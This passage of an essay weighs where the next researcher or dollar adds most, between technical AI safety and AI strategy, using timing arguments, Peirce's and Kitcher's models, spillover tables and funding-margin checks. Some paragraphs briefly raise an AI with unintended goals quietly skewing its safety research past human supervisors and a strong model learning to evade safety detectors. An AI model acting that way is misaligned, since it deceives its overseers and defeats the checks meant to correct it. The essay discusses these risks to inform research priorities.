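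The calculation assumes that AI's help will be either overwhelming or absent. Allowing for something in between doesn't change the result much. If AI is equally likely to add nothing, ten times the existing work or a hundred times the existing work, the next person-year keeps about 37% of its value, and nearly all of that comes from the case in which AI adds nothing. The result therefore depends mostly on the probability that AI's help doesn't arrive in time.

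People who accept the arithmetic disagree about how low that probability can be. The reader who first did the calculation thought it hard to be more than 90% confident that AI would do a vast amount of work on a question before it became urgent, because outsiders might not have access to the best systems, AI might become excellent at engineering long before it was any good at philosophy, and people may need to hear an idea years before they will act on it. One of the original writers replied that 90% is not so demanding for questions far enough in the future. For example, someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space travel before anyone reached the Moon.

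People working on a distant question should probably plan as if AI will never help with it, because that is the case in which their work will matter. They should also consider whether they could contribute more by making that help arrive sooner.

### Questions that cannot wait

The questions to work on now are those people need answered before AI takes over most research, or during the handover. Many concern the handover itself, such as which kinds of research to automate first and how to make sure that AI systems produce sound work instead of large amounts of convincing rubbish. People also need to know which checks on political power stop working once AI does much of a government's work, because some may be hard to restore.

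By contrast, people could probably postpone designing a legal system for coexistence with superintelligent agents, or dividing up the galaxies. Both tasks would be easier with AI advice and better knowledge of the agents. This is a reason to give less weight to several of the grand challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse listed, although they too chose their list partly because some problems will arrive early. Those who favour postponement would still do a little work on most questions, in case they are wrong about which can wait.

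The same distinction applies within technical safety. Making the next few generations of models reliable enough to trust with research is urgent. Planning how to align a superintelligence may be worth leaving to those models, if people have made them reliable. A technical researcher choosing between the two could therefore reasonably work on the nearer problem, even though aligning a superintelligence may matter more in the end.

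Some work has to be done early for practical reasons. One commenter pointed out that strategy consists almost entirely of thinking, which AI can speed up, whereas monitoring for new diseases requires equipment and coalitions require trust. Timing also matters for economic data. A future AI could analyse the American labour market of 2027 far better than today's economists can, but only if somebody collects the data in 2027. A survey of how people use AI at work may therefore stay useful for longer than the first papers based on it.

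Others would do some early work to teach AI to do the rest. Someone who has never done good strategy research will find it hard to tell whether an AI has done any, much as a manager finds it hard to hire for a job they don't understand.

### How much research AI already does

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but was fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records. The steep rise is probably more reliable than the exact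 percentage.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The evaluation organisation METR tried to estimate how this kind of help affects the pace of progress. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration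 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

AI may also struggle with ordinary research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in messy real work than popular forecasts imply. If Naam is right, people have longer before AI takes over the research, and fewer questions can safely wait until then.

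Even rapid growth in AI's share of research does not necessarily make a human newcomer less useful. If AI makes each of 1,000 researchers four times as productive, the field does as much as 4,000 people did before, but the newcomer also does the work of four. Under the logarithmic rule, the newcomer then adds 4w/4,000, or w/1,000, the same as without AI. If AI instead does the work of 3,000 people without supervision, alongside the 1,000 researchers, the newcomer adds only w/4,000. The discount therefore becomes severe when AI no longer needs supervision. Research at Anthropic still looks more like the first case, since somebody supervises even the work that Claude leads.

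### Whether AI will crowd technical work first

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models succeed half the time on checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. It works well for code and mathematics, where success can be checked automatically, and less well for tasks like choosing a research direction.

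This suggests that AI will take over work in technical safety sooner than in strategy. A model building a better detector of dangerous behaviour can run the detector on a thousand examples and count its mistakes. No such test would show whether a proposed treaty will prevent an arms race. AI companies also have their own good reasons to use their agents on safety problems. According to Mint's account of the Anthropic figures, safety received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. If technical safety soon has vast amounts of AI labour and strategy does not, a human researcher will add more in strategy.

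However, much of the safety research that matters most is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a typical task in technical safety, and its staff considered none of them useful. A detector that passes every test on today's models may also fail on a much stronger model that has learned to avoid it, and researchers can't test for that until the stronger model exists.

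Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America, which weakens the case for leaving the conceptual parts of strategy to AI. AI may take longest to become useful on the hardest problems in both technical safety and research on AI's economic and social effects.

If a model has goals its developers did not intend, its safety research could be subtly wrong in ways that suit those goals, and its human supervisors might not notice. Unintentional mistakes are also a problem. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but need a lot of correction. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports the chief scientist's view that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Developers who share that view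 should be slow to hand alignment over to the models.

Work on strategy also requires trustworthy AI. A government that asks an AI how much authority to give AI systems has to know the advice is honest. Whether anyone can safely postpone the other questions therefore depends partly on technical work that makes models trustworthy, which seems to me the best reason to treat at least that part of technical safety as urgent.

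So far, OpenAI has responded to better agents by putting more people into safety. The time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. The increase came from both new staff and people who moved from other work. Growth picked up after the company's response to the Hugging Face incident in July. For now, newcomers to technical safety face growing competition from people as well as from AI.

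AI can write economics papers too. A typical study of AI and jobs involves cleaning data, running standard comparisons and writing up the results, and AI is good at all of these. The French economists who measured which jobs are exposed to AI already had agents do the scoring. OpenAI's results also suggest that AI can do this kind of work, and that a task isn't easy to automate just because it is technical, although they come from AI research and not from economics. Between August and October 2026, its agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar.

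General social-effects research could therefore become crowded with AI labour as fast as technical safety does. It also has the most human researchers to direct AI agents, and they can most easily check results against published data. The economics of transformative AI is less likely to become crowded, because nobody has data from an automated economy to check an economic model's conclusions against. An AI could work through the model's algebra in minutes and still choose the wrong assumptions.

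Whether AI takes on safety work or strategy work first may depend as much on money as on what AI can do. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few policy institutes could pay that for each member of staff. Safety teams inside AI companies can also use models unavailable outside them, so for some time they may get far more AI labour than strategy researchers, even if AI could do both groups' tasks equally well. A foundation could narrow the gap by paying for strategy researchers' use of AI along with their salaries.

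## How to estimate the value of the next researcher in each area

A funder gets the most from a fixed budget by dividing it so that the next dollar would add the same value in every area. If the next strategy researcher would achieve more than the next technical one, funding the strategist instead raises the total, and this stays true until the two returns are equal. A graduate choosing a career only needs to know which area has the higher return now, because one person can't balance whole fields.

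### Peirce's rule for dividing research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out this rule in 1879, in a short note for the US Coast Survey. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) calls it one of the first applications of marginal utility, but says it went almost unnoticed until Rescher rediscovered it a century later. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks one could even call it the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

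Peirce defined the "economic urgency" of a problem as the usefulness of a small gain in precision divided by its cost. Researchers should start with the most urgent problem. Its urgency falls as they make progress, and once it is only as urgent as another problem, they should work on both, keeping the two urgencies equal. A promising new problem should get all the new effort until it is no more urgent than the rest. Peirce's example of falling returns was chemistry. William Wollaston had made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, while a thousand chemists of Peirce's day, with elaborate equipment, could not match them.

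Peirce also gave a formula for repeated measurements of one quantity. Halving the error takes about four times as many observations, and each further gain in precision is worth no more than the one before. Doubling the total effort therefore divides the urgency by between 2.8 and 4, compared with 2 under the rule w/R. The steeper fall seems right for another study of the same gap in youth hiring, but less so for a whole field, where researchers can move on to other questions when one is nearly settled.

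Peirce's theory assumes that researchers want to find the truth. He wrote at the end of the note that the economics are "entirely different" when they want personal distinction.

### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined both motives. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more likely to work, or build models by guesswork. Each chemist therefore chooses crystallography, and they never find the answer if only model-building can solve the problem.

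In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance of success with unlimited people and k expresses how quickly it responds to effort. As an invented example, take 100 chemists, let k be 0.05, and let p be 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building. As in Kitcher's model, at most one method can succeed.

| Chemists using crystallography / model-building | Chance that either succeeds | Added by next person in crystallography | Added by next person in model-building |
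|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60% | 0.02 points | 1.5 points |
| 72 / 28 | 81% | 0.08 points | 0.36 points |
| 57 / 43 | 83% | 0.17 points | 0.17 points |

When all the chemists use crystallography, the next chemist adds about 70 times as much by building models instead, even though that method is only half as promising. The best division is 57 to 43, where the marginal returns of the two methods are equal.

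The middle row shows how ambitious chemists would divide between the methods if they cared only about winning a prize and everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of it. Kitcher pointed out that such chemists can do better as a group than high-minded ones who all pick the best method, and here their split is close to the ideal. But they switch methods until each person's chance of the prize is about the same, which equalizes the average return, not the marginal one. At 72 to 28, no chemist could improve their own chances by switching, yet a newcomer who cares about the molecule would still add four and a half times as much in the less popular method as in the more popular one.

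A field can be small without good reason, because researchers who compete for credit can all choose sensibly by their own standards and still leave too few people in the less promising field.

Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of researchers. In that case, a large community may get stuck on the favoured method, because one researcher switching to the alternative isn't enough to make it worthwhile. A laboratory director could make it worthwhile by moving a whole group at once, as could a funder by paying for a team.

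### An illustrative comparison with spillover

Suppose 1,000 people work on technical safety, 100 on strategy for transformative AI and 10,000 on general social-effects research. These are round numbers for illustration, though 1,000 is close to recent estimates for technical safety. Suppose also that technical safety and strategy matter equally, so both have weight w. If s is the spillover from general research to strategy, then

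effective effort on strategy = 100 + 10,000s.

With logarithmic returns, the next technical researcher adds w/1,000 and the next strategist adds w/(100 + 10,000s). The strategist therefore adds

1,000 / (100 + 10,000s)

times as much as the technical researcher. If marginal returns fall only with the square root of effort, the answer is the square root of this number.

| Spillover (s) | Effective effort on strategy | Strategist's contribution relative to technical researcher's, logarithmic returns | The same, square-root returns |
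|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.09 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2,100 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 10,100 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The choice of curve changes the size of the advantage but not which area has it. If the two areas matter equally, which one has the advantage depends only on whether the spillover is above or below 9%.

The spillover from research on AI's social effects to strategy work is hard to judge in the abstract, but a small study could help. Somebody could pick 50 recent papers on social effects at random and ask strategy researchers how much work each one saves them. Five papers on the same hiring gap should count once if the strategist needed only one of them. If ten of the 50 papers save a month each, and a typical paper takes a year to write, the spillover is 10 months saved for 600 months of work, or 1.7%. The next strategist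 would then add nearly four times as much as the next technical researcher.

The same adjustment applies to technical safety. If another 50,000 AI researchers each contribute 1% as much to safety as a specialist does, the total effort is equivalent to 1,500 specialists instead of 1,000, and the two areas tie at a spillover of 14% instead of 9%.

The next researcher on general social effects also adds value to their own subject and, through spillover, to strategy. At a spillover of 9%, general social-effects research would need about nine times the weight of technical safety for its next researcher to add as much value as the next technical safety researcher. Someone who cares mainly about the people losing work today might well give it that weight.

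### Unequal importance and work that others overtake

If strategy has m times the weight of technical safety, the strategist's relative contribution is m times the figure in the table, and the spillover at which the two areas tie also changes.

| Strategy's weight relative to technical safety's (m) | Spillover at a tie, logarithmic returns | Spillover at a tie, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
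| ½ | 4% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 39% |

The more slowly returns diminish, the more an area's importance matters relative to how crowded it is. If strategy is twice as important as technical safety, then under logarithmic returns the next researcher is worth the same in both areas when strategy already has twice as much effort. Under square-root returns, which diminish more slowly, this happens when strategy has four times as much.

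The same table also covers a 50% chance that AI or other people will overtake the work before anyone needs it. If overtaken work is worth nothing, this chance halves the expected contribution. If only strategy work faces this chance, the top row applies, and with no spillover the strategist's advantage drops from tenfold to fivefold. If only technical work faces it, the bottom row applies, and the advantage rises to twentyfold. If both face the same chance, the comparison doesn't change.

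Michael Dickens used similar arithmetic in a review of AI safety work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He supposed that an AI aligned with human values has perhaps a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. Work on that problem receives much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. If value per dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already invested, as Dickens tentatively assumed, the next dollar does more good for animals. With square-root returns, that is true only if the funding share is below 4%. The review's summary puts the share at under 5%, which may not be low enough, so the conclusion depends on how quickly returns diminish, and nobody has measured that.

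Both curves also assume that each newcomer adds less than the one before. In Kitcher's critical-mass version, the share of possible progress that n people achieve is

3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³,

where M is the number needed to get everything the field can offer. The marginal return rises until the field is half full and then falls. Suppose technical safety and strategy each need 2,000 people. With no spillover, technical safety is exactly half full, and the next strategist adds only about a fifth as much as the next technical researcher. But if 200 people would be enough for strategy, that field is half full too, and its next member adds ten times as much.

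Rozendal and colleagues expect strategy research to follow a curve of roughly this shape, so someone who agrees with them should ask how far along the curve the field is. If strategy researchers are still arguing in their latest papers about what the questions are, a lone newcomer may achieve little.

### Checks at the funding margin

Funders already see many of the projects that would happen if an area had slightly more money. They can compare those projects directly, without having to guess a curve, a weight or a spillover.

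The best project just below a funder's cut-off is a good place to start. Charities tend to advertise their best grants, but the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, argued in 2023 that donors should usually look at what additional dollars would buy. The fund later described nine projects that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, changing details to keep applicants anonymous. Four are technical AI safety projects and two are about AI governance. One technical researcher wanted $60,000 for six months' work on how language models might come to deceive people. A specialist in international law wanted $25,000 to finish a book on governing AI, and someone else wanted $40,000 to study how coalitions form in AI governance. A donor can ask whether the technical project is better than the two governance projects together, which cost $5,000 more.

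If the fund applies one standard to all applicants, it should consider these projects about equally good per dollar, which is Peirce's rule in practice. A donor who keeps preferring the governance projects has reason to think the fund gives that area too little. None of the nine is about the economics of transformative AI. That could mean good proposals on the subject easily pass, or that hardly anybody submits them. A funder could find out by inviting some.

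The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn, comes even closer to Peirce's method. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators specified how the value of another dollar to each applicant would fall as its grant grew. In an earlier round, software used such estimates to give out the money $1,000 at a time, each time to the applicant an evaluator thought would make the best use of it. The 2025 round led to recommendations of $34.33 million.

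Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how the fund would have allocated an extra $5 million or $15 million. METR would have received $220,000 of the extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of the extra $15 million. FAR AI, a technical safety group, would have received $250,000 or $610,000. In strategy and governance, the Centre for the Governance of AI would have received $110,000 or $290,000, and Forethought would have received $80,000 or $170,000.

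The software stops adding to a grant when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, so the last dollar to each organisation should be worth roughly the same. A larger sum for METR means the evaluators thought it could use more money before its returns fell to that level. The sums also depend on how much applicants ask for. One evaluator in an earlier round noticed that applicants who asked for more tended to get more, because the software assumed by default that the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last.

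Funding cut-offs change, so lists from different years are hard to compare. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had many good applications and few donations, and expected to raise its standard substantially. Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown enormously since then, and projects that were rejected in 2023 might pass easily today. For current technical work, a funder could ask about the UK government's Alignment Project, for which the AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 awards and total support of £27 million. The funder would learn more about the value of the next alignment grant from the best rejected proposals than from the 60 winners.

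### What happens without the grant

A funder should also find out what rejected applicants did instead. The legal scholar on the Long-Term Future Fund's list had already written parts of the book with other funding, so a rejection might only have delayed it. Another applicant had a full-time job in industry and wanted $6,000 to work on interpretability at weekends. Without the money, the applicant might have dropped that research or done it as a hobby.

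Suppose a funder follows up 50 rejected technical applicants after a year and finds that 20 did the project anyway. If accepted applicants are similar, 60% of technical grants lead to work that would not otherwise have happened. At $60,000 per grant, each additional project costs $100,000. If 10% of rejected strategy applicants went ahead, each additional strategy project would cost about $67,000 at the same grant size. The comparison should also include what the rejected applicants who didn't do their projects did instead. A technical applicant may take a safety job at an AI company, while an economist may go back to studying recent hiring.

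### Asking researchers and reading their latest work

Surveys can capture judgement that budgets don't show, provided the questions are about the margin. "How important is strategy research?" is about the whole area, so it would be better to ask technical researchers how many new colleagues they would give up for one more good strategist, and to ask strategists the reverse. People often overrate their own subject, so the most useful answers will come from those who have worked in both areas and from grantmakers who read proposals in both. If technical researchers would give up two new colleagues for one strategist, and strategists would not give up one for a technical researcher, the two groups agree that an additional strategist is worth more, despite their opposite biases.

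Respondents also easily confuse marginal and average value. One estimate of the value of a career in AI safety divided the chance that the whole field would avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that the first 500 people probably provide much more than half the value that 1,000 do.

A rougher check is to read the last ten papers in each area by people who recently joined it, and ask whether anyone has used each result and whether another group would have published much the same thing within a year. The typical paper is a better guide than the best one to what an ordinary newcomer would add, though a funder who can pick unusually promising people should consider the best ones too. If eight of the ten technical papers make small improvements to a method that companies are already developing, that part of technical safety is probably crowded, regardless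 of how many people work on it. Recent strategy papers often have not had time to influence anyone, so it is fairer to judge them by whether a specific official or company could act on them.

These checks can disagree in informative ways. If grantmakers rate strategy highly but the strategy proposals below their funding cut-offs are poor, the area may lack capable people more than money. A talented newcomer could then add a great deal, even though another grant to the existing applicants would add little.

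### Why strategy resisted Dalton's model

In 2017 Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt's, tried to compare the two kinds of work with a mathematical model. According to the Future of Life Institute interview, the model described how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. It was meant partly to estimate how much existential risk would fall if a funder spent more on strategy research instead of technical research.

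Technical work fitted the model better because it had clearer feedback loops. Researchers who improve a reinforcement learning method can test whether the resulting system behaves more safely, and so start to relate spending to results. Spending more on the ethical side of strategy might be vital, but its effect was hard to quantify.

Strategy research works by influencing other people's decisions, and usually nobody can observe what they would have decided without it. *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a project summary from the Future of Life Institute, describes a related model that Cotton-Barratt planned to build. It would estimate the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work using forecasts of when AI would arrive, expert judgement, and past attempts to predict how people should deal with coming challenges. These inputs help in deciding when to do research, but they are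 little help in predicting whether a minister will follow its advice.

Leaving something out of the model because it is hard to quantify amounts to giving it a value of zero. A crude estimate with a wide range is better. Suppose a $1 million strategy project has a 5% chance of persuading funders to move $100 million of technical spending to projects that are 20% better. Its expected value is 0.05 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $1 million of ordinary technical spending, so it breaks even. At a 1% chance it would be a poor investment, and at 20% an excellent one. Nobody knows the true probability, but funders could improve their guesses by recording their plans before they read strategy research and their decisions afterwards.

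### How much personal fit can outweigh

So far we have assumed that newcomers are equally good at both kinds of work. Real people are usually better at one, and for many of them this difference will determine which area they should choose. Let f be someone's productivity in technical safety, relative to a typical researcher in that area, divided by their productivity in strategy, relative to a typical strategy researcher. Technical safety is the better choice for them if f is larger than the strategist's relative contribution in the spillover table.

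With logarithmic returns and no spillover, f has to exceed 10 for technical safety to be the better choice. The threshold falls to 5 at a spillover of 1% and to 1.7 at 5%. With square-root returns, the thresholds for the same three spillovers are 3.2, 2.2 and 1.3. A programmer who would be three times as productive as a typical safety researcher but half as productive as a typical strategist has an f of 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, which is enough to favour technical safety at a spillover of 1% under either curve. An economist with the opposite strengths has an f of one sixth and should choose strategy even at a spillover of 20%, where the crowding favours technical safety by about two to one.

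Gaps between researchers can be this large. Oliver Z described a model for valuing efforts to train AI safety researchers that treats the average scientist as worth about ten times the average new PhD graduate. But that gap is between two people and comes mostly from experience and selection, whereas f compares one person's prospects in two fields. Someone who would be brilliant at both has an f close to 1 and should pay more attention to crowding. Flynn's old warning that very few people could untangle strategic questions suggests that f is often high, at least for that kind of research.

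The estimate should also include the odds of finding a position. If a graduate has a 60% chance of a technical job and a 15% chance of one in strategy, and would do unrelated work otherwise, the difference in odds multiplies the relative value of technical safety by four. Retraining takes up a larger share of the available time when the deadline is closer. An established alignment researcher who needs two years to learn enough economics loses a fifth of the next ten years, but half of the next four.

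Most people can't estimate f just by thinking about it. They could spend a month on a small project in each area and ask experienced researchers to compare the results with those of other beginners. Dickens made a similar judgement about himself when he chose to review AI policy advocacy and animal welfare instead of technical research, partly because other people knew more about technical work and many grantmakers were already looking for neglected ideas there.

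Years after his note, Peirce advised funders to continue research for which people had been trained and instruments bought, but to spend new money mainly on opening up new fields, because he expected these to yield more, and for longer. By the same reasoning, a researcher with ten years' experience in interpretability should need a much stronger case for moving into strategy than a student who has not yet specialised.
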